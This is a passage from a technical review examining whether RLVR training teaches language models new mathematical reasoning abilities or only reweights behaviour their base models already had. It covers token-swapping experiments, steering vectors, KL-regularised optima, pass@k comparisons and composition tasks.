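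Training occasionally promoted tokens that were very unlikely in the base model. About 5% of DAPO's top choices at high-divergence positions had a probability below 1% in the base model, while for SimpleRL the share was close to zero. In the forward test on AIME 2024, about 410 tokens per answer came from the DAPO model, including those identical to the base model's choice. If the 5% share also applies there, a typical answer contained about 20 tokens that the base model would almost never have sampled. DAPO's looser upper clip made such promotions more common. Meng and colleagues note that the stronger models promote unlikely tokens more often and that these rare cases may matter for the improvement. Swapping in only the unlikely tokens, or all except those, would test this.

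*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* claims that no promoted token was outside the base model's top five, but its table lists such tokens at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions. In the pair with the highest figure, these tokens made up about 3% of all disagreements.

The ranks also depend on the text before each token. Meng and colleagues compared the models on answers written by the trained model, so the base model ranked each candidate based on the trained model's preceding text. The base model can therefore rank a token highly because it obviously continues a line of reasoning, even if the base model would rarely have started that line of reasoning.

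### Can something simpler supply the same tokens?

Zhang and colleagues looked for ways to get GRPO's accuracy gain without using the trained model's choices. They used 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, on which GRPO had raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Every method could use up to 8,192 tokens per answer, and the table gives the average accuracy over 16 answers to each problem.

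| How the base model writes the answer | Accuracy | Share of the GRPO gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 10.0% | 0% |
| Begins with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Begins with "Alright, I" | 11.6% | 17% |
| Begins with "Alright", then uses its own top token wherever the models' top tokens differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| Uses the trained model's top token wherever the models' top tokens differ | 18.4% | 90% |
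| Inserts "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% | None |

They also tried power sampling, which sharpens the base model's distribution without training. It aims to sample whole answers in proportion to their probability raised to a power, here the fourth, so an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Computing this distribution directly is impossible for long texts, so the method writes an answer in blocks and repeatedly proposes changes, which it accepts or rejects according to their probability. Karan and Du, who introduced the method in 2025, had reported results close to GRPO's on MATH-500.

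In the new tests, power sampling raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while GRPO reached 84.4%. On the AIME problems, power sampling did not consistently improve on always choosing the most likely token. These results count against the simplest form of the reweighting view, in which RLVR just makes likely answers more likely, but they may depend on the number of proposals and the length limit. Power sampling also raised the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Sharpening can encourage repetition because models often assign high probability to repeated text.

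Taking the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed worked much better. Unlike the test in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, this one isn't guaranteed to match the trained model, because the base model samples at random everywhere else. About 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, and the mixture recovered 90% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500 it recovered 87% to 107% in three pairs of models, including a Llama pair.

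The few swaps changed the whole answer. The mixed answers averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and almost twice the base model's 3,248. However, the mixed answers remained more varied than the trained model's. Among 16 answers to a problem, the mixture produced 9.7 different openings on average, compared with 3.2 for the trained model and 15.6 for the base model.

### What the opening word and the later tokens contribute

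The GRPO model usually began its answers with "Alright, I have this problem", so every mixed answer also began with "Alright". Zhang and colleagues recovered about a third of the gain by forcing the base model to start with this word and letting it write the rest itself. The word has no mathematical content, so it probably cues a more careful style of writing.

The size of the gain from forcing the opening is uncertain. Extending the opening to "Alright, I" halved the gain, and the base model's accuracy varied between 8.2% and 10.3% across separate runs. The trained model's later tokens have a clearer effect. Swapping them in after the same opening added another 5.2 points (interval 3.1 to 7.6). Using the base model's top token at the same positions added only 1.5 points, so most of the benefit came from the trained model's particular choices rather than from reduced randomness.

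The trained model also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. But adding the word by rule made the base model worse. One rule inserted "Wait" whenever the base model started a new section straight after a formula, and accuracy fell to 4.5%. Another inserted it whenever it was among the five most likely tokens, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. These rules are crude, and a method that chose better places to insert the word might still help.

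One problem shows how a well-placed "Wait" can work. It asks how many pairs of whole numbers (x, y) between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so the solutions fall into two families of 67 and 51 pairs. The sizes add up to 118, but (0, 0) belongs to both families, so the answer is 117. The base model failed in all 16 attempts.

In one mixed answer, the base model reached 118 and was about to start a new section. The trained model instead supplied the token "Wait", and the base model then wrote most of the check that found the duplicate. Of the 16 mixed answers, 10 were correct. In another problem, about a rhombus, "Wait" also led to text questioning a wrong assumption, but the model kept the assumption and gave a wrong answer.

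Words that signal a pause are a small part of what the trained model changes. Zhang and colleagues classified 9,099 replacements from successful mixed answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About 75% were ordinary wording changes, 12% changed the formatting of formulas, and 2% were numbers. Words that open an answer or signal a pause made up another 2%. Nobody has tested how much each group contributes. A few of the wording changes may matter a great deal, and most may only be differences in style.

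The results on the hardest problems are weaker evidence than they seem. On eight problems, the base model and the trained model both failed all 16 attempts, while the mixture solved each at least once. Zhang and colleagues warn that they selected these problems because the mixture solved them. When they drew 256 mixed answers per problem, accuracy on the eight fell from 9.4% to 3.6%, as it tends to when problems are selected for lucky successes.

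The paper's full title describes the trained model's choices as "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", while Meng and colleagues describe the resulting lines of reasoning as accessible to the base model. These descriptions differ less than they seem to, because a disagreement in the replacement test means only that the trained model's token was not the base model's first choice. If the base model gives that token a probability of 40% and its first choice 60%, it will still sample the trained model's token about a third of the time at the temperature of 0.6 used in these tests. Zhang and colleagues also say their results do not establish that reinforcement learning creates lines of reasoning unavailable to the base model.

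### Steering the base model without changing its weights

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* that the base model already has reasoning skills and training teaches it when to use them. They tested this by changing the base model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) rather than its tokens.

Venhoff and colleagues started with about 430,000 sentences written by models that reason at length, which they call thinking models. For each thinking model, an algorithm grouped the sentences by the activations they produced, and 10 to 20 groups seemed enough to cover the main kinds of reasoning step. The researchers then trained a steering vector for each group, which is a list of numbers that, when added to the base model's activations, makes it more likely to write that kind of sentence. While the base model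 wrote an answer, the thinking model processed the same text, and a classifier used the thinking model's activations to select which vector to apply at each token.

Steering only 12% of tokens recovered up to 91% of the accuracy gap between the base and thinking models on GSM8K and MATH500. Results on GSM8K varied widely. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 37.8% to 63.4%, just over halfway to the thinking model's 83.4%. Most of the thinking models were trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The exception was QwQ-32B, which Venhoff and colleagues describe as trained with RLVR. Steering raised its base model's GSM8K accuracy from 92.6% to 94.8%, which is 58% of a gap of only 3.8 points. With one RLVR model and such a small gap, these results are weak evidence about what RLVR teaches.

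The method left the base model's weights unchanged but added trained parameters. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 entries, so 15 steering vectors plus the general one that Venhoff and colleagues also used would contain about 65,000 parameters, far more than the 13 that Morris and colleagues trained to obtain much of the RLVR gain. The steering vectors were also trained on the thinking model's sentences, so they could encode how to perform a step as well as trigger it. The thinking model still determined when to apply them, just as the trained model supplied the tokens in the swapping experiments.

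A result from Ward, Lin and colleagues fits less easily with the idea that only the timing changes. They used a base model's activations to calculate a steering vector for backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. Adding the vector induced backtracking in the reasoning model fine-tuned from that base model, but not in the base model. The base model evidently had an internal pattern related to backtracking, but fine-tuning had to connect it to the behaviour.

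## Does a small, local change show that RL only reweights existing behaviour?

RLVR leaves most stored weights and most token choices nearly unchanged, but without further premises, neither observation shows that it can't have taught the model anything new.

The argument from parameters has three premises:

1. RLVR changes few parameters, and changes them only slightly.
2. A slight change to few parameters makes only a small difference to the model's behaviour.
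3. A small difference in behaviour can make existing abilities more reliable but cannot add new ones.

The argument from tokens also has three:

1. The trained model's next-token distribution differs clearly from the base model's at only a minority of positions.
2. At those positions, the trained model prefers tokens that were already fairly likely in the base model.
3. If every step of an answer was fairly likely in the base model, the base model could already produce the answer.

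Both arguments conclude that RLVR only reweights existing behaviour. Their opening premises are roughly right, although the claim that few parameters change holds only for weights stored in bf16, since nearly all weights change in float32. The claim that training promotes likely tokens is also mostly right, with exceptions at about 5% of the high-divergence positions in the DAPO model. The remaining premises are much weaker, and the conclusion is less clear than it looks.

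### Any trained model is a reweighting of its base model

An algorithm with a KL penalty tries to maximise the expected reward minus a charge for moving away from the base model:

J(π) = E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the base model, π is the model in training, x is the question and y is a whole answer. If the model could represent any distribution over answers, the best one would be the ideal target from Zhu and colleagues' three-gate theory, with the base model as the reference:

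π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, rewrite the objective for one question as β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*.

The formula multiplies the base model's probabilities and adds nothing to them, but this doesn't prove the reweighting view, because every trained model fits the formula. For any π, setting R equal to β · ln(π/π₀) makes the formula return exactly π. Even a model that learned a new language from textbooks through SFT would be a reweighting of its base model in this sense. The reweighting claim is informative only if it includes how improbable the behaviour was before training.

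With a pass-or-fail reward, the formula makes a more specific prediction. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, show that if the base model solves a problem with probability c, the optimal model solves it with probability

e^(1/β) · c / (1 − c + e^(1/β) · c)

and every correct answer becomes more likely by the same factor. That factor can't exceed 1/c, since the correct answers together can't have a probability above 1. It can't exceed e^(1/β) either. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) gives a similar limit for rewards between −R_max and R_max, where the factor lies between e^(−2R_max/β) and e^(2R_max/β).

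These limits are very loose. With β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, e^(1/β) is about 7 × 10¹⁰. If the base model solves a problem once in ten billion attempts, the optimal model would solve it 88% of the time. GRPO also averages its penalty over the tokens of an answer, which weakens it further for long answers, and DAPO has no penalty. So even if RLVR followed the formula exactly, it could make behaviour that nobody would ever see from the base model usual in the trained model.

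Training does not follow the formula exactly. If every correct answer became more likely by the same factor, pass@k could not fall for any k. Yet ProRL, with up to 8,192 attempts per question, failed on 163 questions that its base model had solved, and solved only 36 that its base model had not. Some of these differences may be luck, but the imbalance suggests that training also makes some correct answers less likely. One likely reason is that the formula treats each question separately, while the model uses the same weights for every question, so an update that helps with one can hurt another.

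### Forty likely steps can make an unlikely answer

The argument from tokens assumes that an answer made of likely steps is itself likely. Suppose the trained and base models agree everywhere in an answer except at 40 positions, about as many as the cross-sampling experiment swapped for SimpleRL. At each of them, the trained model is nearly certain of its choice, and the base model would make the same choice with probability 0.8. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The base model is therefore less likely to write this answer than the trained model by a factor of

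0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 0.00013, or about 1 in 7,500

If the base model would make each of the 40 choices with probability 0.2 instead, the factor is 0.2⁴⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸. Each chosen token would still rank fourth or higher, because four likelier tokens would bring the total probability above 1. So evidence that training promotes highly ranked tokens doesn't rule out answers that the base model would never produce in practice.

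But neither number is the base model's chance of solving the problem, because many different texts can be correct and any particular long text is improbable, even one the model has just written. Wu and colleagues measured an average token entropy of about 0.17 nats for Qwen2.5-32B on the AIME 2024 problems, in answers averaging 1,247 tokens. A typical answer therefore had a probability of around e⁻²¹², or 10⁻⁹², yet 18% of the model's answers were correct.

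How novel the trained model's answers are depends on how many of the 40 choices affect the outcome. If 35 concern wording and only five decide whether the answer is correct, the base model makes all five with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, in the first case and 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125, in the second. Most of the replacements that Zhang and colleagues classified in their mixed answers were ordinary changes of wording, so the probability of the exact text probably makes the trained model's answers look far more novel than they are.

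Comparing this factor with the base model's success rate also shows whether training has done more than favour correct answers. If the base model solves a problem 8% of the time, any correct answer can become at most 12.5 times as likely under the formula. If training makes one correct answer 7,500 times as likely, it has therefore also favoured that answer over other correct ones. It may have favoured a particular style as well as correctness.

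Compounding also undermines the premise that small differences in behaviour can't add abilities, as in the five-step example. If success requires all 40 choices, raising the probability of each from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the chance of making them all from 1 in 7,500 to 1 in 68. Raising each probability to 0.99 raises that chance to 67%.

### What a count of changed weights can limit

Five per cent of a 7-billion-parameter model is 350 million parameters, which take up 700 megabytes in bf16. That is plenty of room for new knowledge. The updates also have nearly full rank, so they are not strictly confined to a few directions.

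Neither the number of weights changed nor the size of the change determines how much a model's behaviour changes. Many language models multiply their final internal signal by a few thousand stored scaling factors just before computing the token scores, or logits. In an 8-billion-parameter model with 4,096 such factors, doubling them all would change only about 0.00005% of the parameters but would double every logit. This is equivalent to halving the temperature at every position of every text. By contrast, the rotation that Zhu and colleagues applied to their model rewrote whole matrices without changing the output.

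A defender of the argument can reply that full rank exaggerates how complex the updates are. Yu and colleagues measured the stable rank, which divides the sum of an update's squared singular values by the largest of them. It equals 1 if the update lies entirely along one direction and reaches the full rank only if all directions are equally strong. The median across weight matrices was 16 for DeepScaleR, the RLVR model. It was 9 for a model that learned from DeepScaleR by on-policy distillation and 46 for one that learned from it by SFT. Keeping only the strongest 1% of the update's singular directions and rescaling the result to the original size recovered the full gain in reasoning for the distilled model, but failed for the SFT model.

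This is good evidence that a simple update can be enough, but simplicity in this sense doesn't limit how much behaviour can change either. Doubling the scaling factors is even simpler, because a single number describes it, and it affects every prediction.

The 13-parameter update holds 208 bits, which limits how much training can learn from the data but not how far the trained model's behaviour can differ from the base model's.

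In the example with 40 choices, picking out one path with a probability of 0.2⁴⁰ takes about 93 bits, because 0.2⁴⁰ is about 2⁻⁹³. An update of 208 bits could therefore store two such paths but not hundreds. If the update raises accuracy on hundreds of new problems, it must rely on a general procedure that the frozen weights already largely contain.

This is the strongest form of the argument from parameters. It supports the claim that the necessary knowledge was in the base model, but not the claim that the base model could use it without training. It also applies only to the part of the gain that such a small update can achieve.

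### Are the two kinds of localisation connected?

Even if only a few tokens matter, that would not explain why few weights change. In an ordinary network, each weight matrix helps compute the prediction at every position, so a gradient from one token can reach almost all the weights. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that two different positions can also produce nearly the same parameter update. A thousand tokens with similar updates might therefore move the weights in fewer directions than ten tokens with different updates.

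On-policy distillation shows more clearly that sparse updates don't imply mere reweighting, because its updates are sparse even though the teacher supplies a target at every position. Yu and colleagues also tried distillation while training only the weights that RLVR had changed. The student still learned, though generally less well than when they trained the weights that distillation had changed. Evidently, training the same set of weights can work with two very different signals.

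The changes that reinforcement learning makes to token choices can also be transferred to a network with entirely different weights. Direct On-Policy Distillation compares a small model before and after reinforcement learning, calculates the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and uses these ratios to train a larger model (the student) on its own answers. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) used only the 10% of positions in each answer where the two versions of the small model differed most. In tests with two pairs of small models and four students of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this gave higher accuracy on competition mathematics than using all positions in seven of eight settings, and equal accuracy in the other.

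These results fit the claim that the useful changes are concentrated at a minority of positions, but better scores with fewer tokens don't prove it. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) reports that a 0.6-billion-parameter student reached 38.4% accuracy when it learned from a random 80% of tokens and 30.2% when it learned from all of them. Random subsets of every tested size from 40% to 90% did better than the full set. Some of the benefit of leaving tokens out may therefore not depend on which tokens remain.

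The localised changes in weights and in token distributions more plausibly share a cause. On-policy training usually changes both the weights and the logits only a little. Rounding to bf16 hides small changes to large weights, and softmax makes small logit changes nearly invisible where one token is almost certain. Both kinds of change could then look local even if training acted on all weights and token positions. This would also explain why SFT on another model's text tends to change more weights and more token distributions.

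Researchers could test this explanation with published models. DeepScaleR and JustRL started from the same base model, but JustRL's update was about seven times as large and left far fewer weights unchanged. If small updates cause both kinds of localisation, JustRL should also differ from the base model at a larger share of token positions than DeepScaleR does.

### Can training reach answers the base model never samples?

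In the first version of their paper, Wu and colleagues gave an argument for the reweighting view that does not depend on localisation. A model's support is the set of answers to which it gives a probability above zero. They argued that on-policy training cannot add a correct answer to the support, because it can reward only what the model samples. They concluded that the trained model's pass@k, for unlimited k, cannot exceed the base model's.

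As they acknowledge, softmax never gives a token a probability of zero. Unless the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens, every finite text is in the support of every model. With unlimited attempts, both models would then solve every problem that has a correct answer of finite length, so the theorem cannot be used to distinguish them.

Training can also raise the probability of an answer the model has never sampled. Lowering the probability of wrong answers leaves more probability for all the others. Since the model uses the same weights for every problem, learning to check a calculation in one problem can make it more likely to do so in another.

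To make the argument practical, Wu and colleagues replaced zero with a small threshold, such as 1 in 10,000. They derived an upper limit on how probable an answer below that threshold can become after one more update, provided the model's KL divergence from the base model has so far been at most δ. But the limit is at least √(2δ) when δ is below half a nat, and for larger δ it exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out. In the example with 40 choices at 0.8, the divergence over the whole answer is about 8.9 nats.

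A later version of the paper, with "RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin" in its title, drops the theorem and calculates what a finite number of attempts can show. If 8,192 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.037%, or 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence. A solution that appears once in 7,500 attempts would be missing from about a third of samples that size.

The later version also suggests two reasons why a model may solve new problems after training. Training may make the model better at combining skills that each worked only some of the time, or it may make its answers fit the format that the checker expects. In one set of puzzles, the base model often wrote fractions or lists in a form that the checker rejected. Wu and colleagues therefore cleaned up its answers before comparing the models, so that better formatting would not be mistaken for a new ability.

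The support argument is strongest for methods that sample only once. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) analyses training on a fixed collection of answers from the base model. Further passes over the collection cannot add a correct answer that is missing from it. If the missing answers have total probability m under the optimal model π\*, the best achievable value of the objective is lower by β · ln(1/(1 − m)), however well the optimiser works.

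RLVR avoids this limit because it samples new answers after each update, and progress on easier problems can make a rare answer common enough to reward. But the model needs to get some answers right at the start.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested how much initial success is enough. The tasks used two operations on five-digit strings. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both. Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters first learned each operation separately, to nearly perfect accuracy. None then solved any of 150 test problems, even with 64 attempts at each.

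After 150 GRPO updates, two of the models still solved none of the problems. The third, Gemma-3-1B, solved 47.6% of them on a single attempt, averaged over three runs. Before GRPO, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, according to its training logs. When Qu gave the models 100 worked examples of combined operations before GRPO, all three improved substantially during GRPO.

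These results are evidence for the practical version of the support argument, since the two models without successes learned nothing. They also show that very few successes can be enough, at least for a simple task. Testing only on the 150 problems would have suggested that the base model could not produce Gemma's later solutions, but the training logs show that similar solutions were already there, though extremely rare. Qu concludes that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on which skills and complete solutions the base model already has.

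### What the findings would look like if RL built new abilities

For each finding, the table compares what researchers have observed with what they would expect to observe if RLVR taught models to solve problems that their base models could not solve in any practical number of attempts.

| Finding | If RLVR built new abilities | Does the observed result count against this? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bf16 weights that stay the same | Could still be high, since small steps and rounding hide changes whatever the model learns | No |
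| Smallest update that gives the gain | Large if the ability needed many new facts or procedures, but possibly tiny if it combined existing skills | Yes for new knowledge, where a few hundred bits are enough; no for new combinations |
| Share of positions where the models differ | Could still be low, since spelling, copying and routine arithmetic fill much of any answer | No |
| Base model's ranking of the promoted tokens | High if familiar steps came in a new order, often low if the steps themselves were new | Partly: most ranked high, but DAPO also promoted some very unlikely ones |
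| Effect of swapping in the trained model's tokens | Would still transfer much of the gain, because the trained model supplies the decisive choices | No |
| Success over many attempts | Close to zero before training and clearly higher afterwards, even at large k; for a new combination, the base model would already perform each skill separately | Depends on the task and the base model |

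## What do direct tests for new abilities show?

Researchers can test for new abilities directly by checking whether a trained model solves problems that its base model cannot. On standard mathematics benchmarks, RLVR mostly makes models more reliable, and a trained model often solves fewer problems than its base model when both get hundreds of attempts. But in artificial tasks where researchers control what the model knew before training, RLVR has produced procedures that the base model almost never used.

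### Base models given many attempts

Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions using pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models caught up as k grew and often overtook them. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model's pass rate at k = 128 was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's. Yue and colleagues concluded that training made correct answers more frequent but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

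In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison while testing a new training method. They trained five models on part of DAPO's collection of mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of MATH500 problems solved.

| Starting model | Before, 1 attempt | After RLVR, 1 attempt | Before, 256 attempts | After RLVR, 256 attempts | After curriculum, 256 attempts |
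|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.8 | 66.4 | 95.4 | 95.6 | 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.7 | 24.0 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 95.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3 | 46.2 | 91.7 | 96.4 | 94.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.2 | 12.4 | 73.6 | 55.4 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 15.2 | 13.4 | 78.2 | 84.2 | 85.6 |

The Llama model shows the pattern that Yue and colleagues described. After ordinary RLVR, it did better with a single attempt but solved 91 fewer of the 500 problems within 256 attempts. Qwen3-8B improved with both one attempt and 256, so not every model shows the pattern. Across all five models and three benchmarks, ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points.

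Some of these scores are suspiciously low. DeepSeek had already trained the last model to write long chains of reasoning, yet it solved only 15% of MATH500 and none of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt. A short limit on answer length or a checker that missed correct answers could explain this. If so, some of the gains after training may come from shorter or better-formatted answers.

### What pass@k can miss

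A correct final answer can be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have about a 23% chance (1 − 0.999²⁵⁶) of finding the right one in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. The Llama model in the table solved none of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt but 53.3% in 256, and some of those successes may be guesses. If so, RLVR could lower pass@256 merely by making the model's wrong answers less varied. Yue and colleagues read a sample of correct answers to check the reasoning, but this takes a lot of work when the texts are long.

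A finite number of failed attempts also cannot show that a model is unable to solve a problem. Cai and colleagues calculate that if 256 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 9% of GRPO groups of eight attempts would contain at least one correct answer, so a problem that looks unsolvable in the test could still supply rewards during training.

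Chance can also make a problem look newly solved. Suppose two identical models each solve a problem in 1% of attempts. With 64 attempts, each model has a 47% chance of solving it at least once, so the chance that the first fails and the second succeeds is 25%. The reverse is equally likely. A list of newly solved problems is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the problems the trained model no longer solves.

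Whether a test can reveal new abilities also depends on its problems. Before RLVR, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could already solve all but 23 of the MATH500 problems in 256 attempts, so few problems remained that could show a new ability. Harder problems are more likely to show one, but the model may never solve the hardest ones during training, which leaves RLVR with no correct answers to reinforce.

### Longer training and help from a teacher

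*ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed despite extensive sampling. But in the comparison with up to 8,192 attempts, the questions the model could no longer solve after ProRL far outnumbered those it could newly solve.

Cai and colleagues tried to make hard problems useful for training. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when every answer in the group fails, so their method first samples up to 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems the model rarely or never solves. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the model trains on those solutions with SFT. The model then trains with GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include some it can already solve. The whole cycle runs three times.

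This curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models. By the paper's count, the trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had failed to solve in 256 attempts. That count may be inaccurate, because it includes 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while the model's benchmark scores imply 53. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR outperformed the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks.

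More seriously, the gains cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone. Over three rounds, each model learned from 60 to 103 teacher solutions, which could have introduced methods it did not know. Cai and colleagues compare the curriculum only with the starting models and ordinary RLVR. Training on the same teacher solutions without GRPO would show how much of the gain came from the teacher.

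### Learning to combine known steps

Composition experiments teach a model the parts of a skill without showing it how to combine them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught models individual functions, then used reinforcement learning to train them to apply one function to the result of another. The models learned to combine the functions and transferred this skill to new settings. But their ordinary pretraining may have included many examples of similar combinations, so the experiment cannot fully distinguish learning to combine steps from strengthening an existing tendency.

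Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pretraining a small model themselves, using only text that rewrote strings of letters according to a set of rules. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another might turn "bc" into "a". The text applied one rule at a time, either expanding a letter or contracting a group of letters. In the later GRPO training, the model had to contract a long string to a single target letter, and it received a reward if the final letter was right and the steps followed the required format.

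Answers could be no longer than 256 tokens. The easiest problems fitted within this limit when the model applied one rule at a time, but the harder ones took at least one more step than the limit allowed, so the model had to combine rules to solve them. With the two rules above, for example, it could rewrite "bae" directly as "a". Since the researchers knew every rule, they could check whether each shortcut was valid.

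Given 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per difficulty level, the pretrained model solved 10 at the easiest level, three at the next, one at the third and none at the two hardest. After GRPO, the model solved problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts, although its training had covered only the first three levels. The valid shortcuts became more common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule contractions by about 12,500. By the end, most of the shortcuts that combined successive steps had already appeared at earlier checkpoints.

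Rejection fine-tuning, which trains only on successful answers, improved faster at first but then levelled off. It also produced many more invalid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified calculation that ignores clipping and the KL penalty. Suppose n of the G answers in a group succeed, and a certain shortcut appears in k⁺ successful answers and k⁻ failed ones. GRPO then encourages the shortcut if

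k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

is positive, and discourages it if the result is negative. For example, if two of four answers succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures, the result is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2. GRPO discourages the shortcut, while rejection fine-tuning copies it along with the rest of the successful answer.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can build a procedure that was practically absent before. GRPO added a valid way to compress the work. The result is weaker evidence that the pretrained model could not solve the problems, because the length limit ruled out the long method it had learned in pretraining. With a longer limit, it might have solved some of them one rule at a time.

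The same paper tests Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits. To keep the model from relying on any prior knowledge, the researchers represented the logical operations with unfamiliar symbols. They used SFT to teach it to remove one operation at a time, then applied GRPO with a limit of 128 tokens. The fine-tuned model rarely solved circuits that were too long for this one-at-a-time method, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 57 of 160 such circuits within 16 attempts, and a check of every step found that none of these solutions relied on an invalid one.

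The new procedures generalised only slightly beyond training. The model correctly applied one shortcut that it had never needed in training on seven of nine circuits, but that shortcut closely resembled the ones it had learned. It never used a structurally different shortcut, which reduces "(X and Y) or X" to X, on the 11 circuits where it was available.

In these experiments, the pretraining text had to include sequences of steps that GRPO could later compress, not just the individual steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often contractions followed one another in that text. When such chains were rare, GRPO never reliably produced shortcuts. A control model pretrained on about as many contractions overall as a successful one, but in shorter chains, also failed.

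Qu's string experiments support the same conclusion. All three models had nearly mastered each operation, but GRPO by itself helped only the model that had already solved a few of the training problems. Before GRPO, that model had solved none of the test problems.

### Changes inside the model

Another way to look for new abilities is to examine the model's internal activations. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each set of activations as a combination of a few features, in this case 32 out of 12,288. People can often tell what a feature represents by looking at the text where it is active. Autoencoders trained on different checkpoints would produce different sets of features, so the researchers trained one on activations from all the checkpoints.

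Only about ten features of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model changed substantially during 600 steps of GRPO on mathematics, mostly in the late layers. Those that became stronger were active on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

The scores also suggest that the model mainly learned to format its answers correctly. The reward required a correct answer inside a particular marker. Training raised the share of responses with a correct answer inside the marker from 5.0% to 17.5%, and the share that used the marker at all from 9.2% to 53.3%. When the researchers ignored formatting, accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Adding the strengthened features to the base model's activations produced similar scores to training.

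To test whether RLVR had enabled a model to solve new problems, the researchers used a mathematics model of the same size. They found 29 GSM8K problems that the trained model got right but the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. The base model solved all 29 at least once in 64 random samples. On average, 23.5% of its individual attempts were correct, so RLVR added little on these problems except reliability. Because there were only 29 problems, up to about 10% of the problems fixed by such training could still be ones the base model would not solve in 64 attempts, at 95% confidence.

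In a simpler test from the same paper, the base model was given a few worked examples in the prompt instead of being trained. Unlike token swapping, this test uses nothing from the trained model. The examples raised accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the same as the 76.0% reached after RLVR. On the harder MATH-500, they raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after RLVR. The examples therefore recovered 97% of the RLVR gain on GSM8K but only 36% on MATH-500. The rest of the MATH-500 gain isn't necessarily a new ability, since better prompts or more attempts might recover more of it.

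Longer training seemed to improve the reasoning as well as the formatting. The researchers trained the first model for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate and report that its accuracy, ignoring format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The paper's text describes this as a gain over the point where training had levelled off, but its table lists 30.0% as the base model's score. The published scores fit a test of 120 problems, so the gain amounts to 13 more correct answers and could be partly due to chance. It is a promising sign of real improvement, but it does not show that the model solved any problem its base model could not.

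The researchers also identified a set of features that seemed to support arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features had almost no effect. But strengthening the arithmetic features in the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points gained from RLVR. These features stayed active as the trained model generated text but faded in the base model. RLVR may therefore have trained the model to sustain a computation it could already start, which is more than a change of format.

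### Models that search for information

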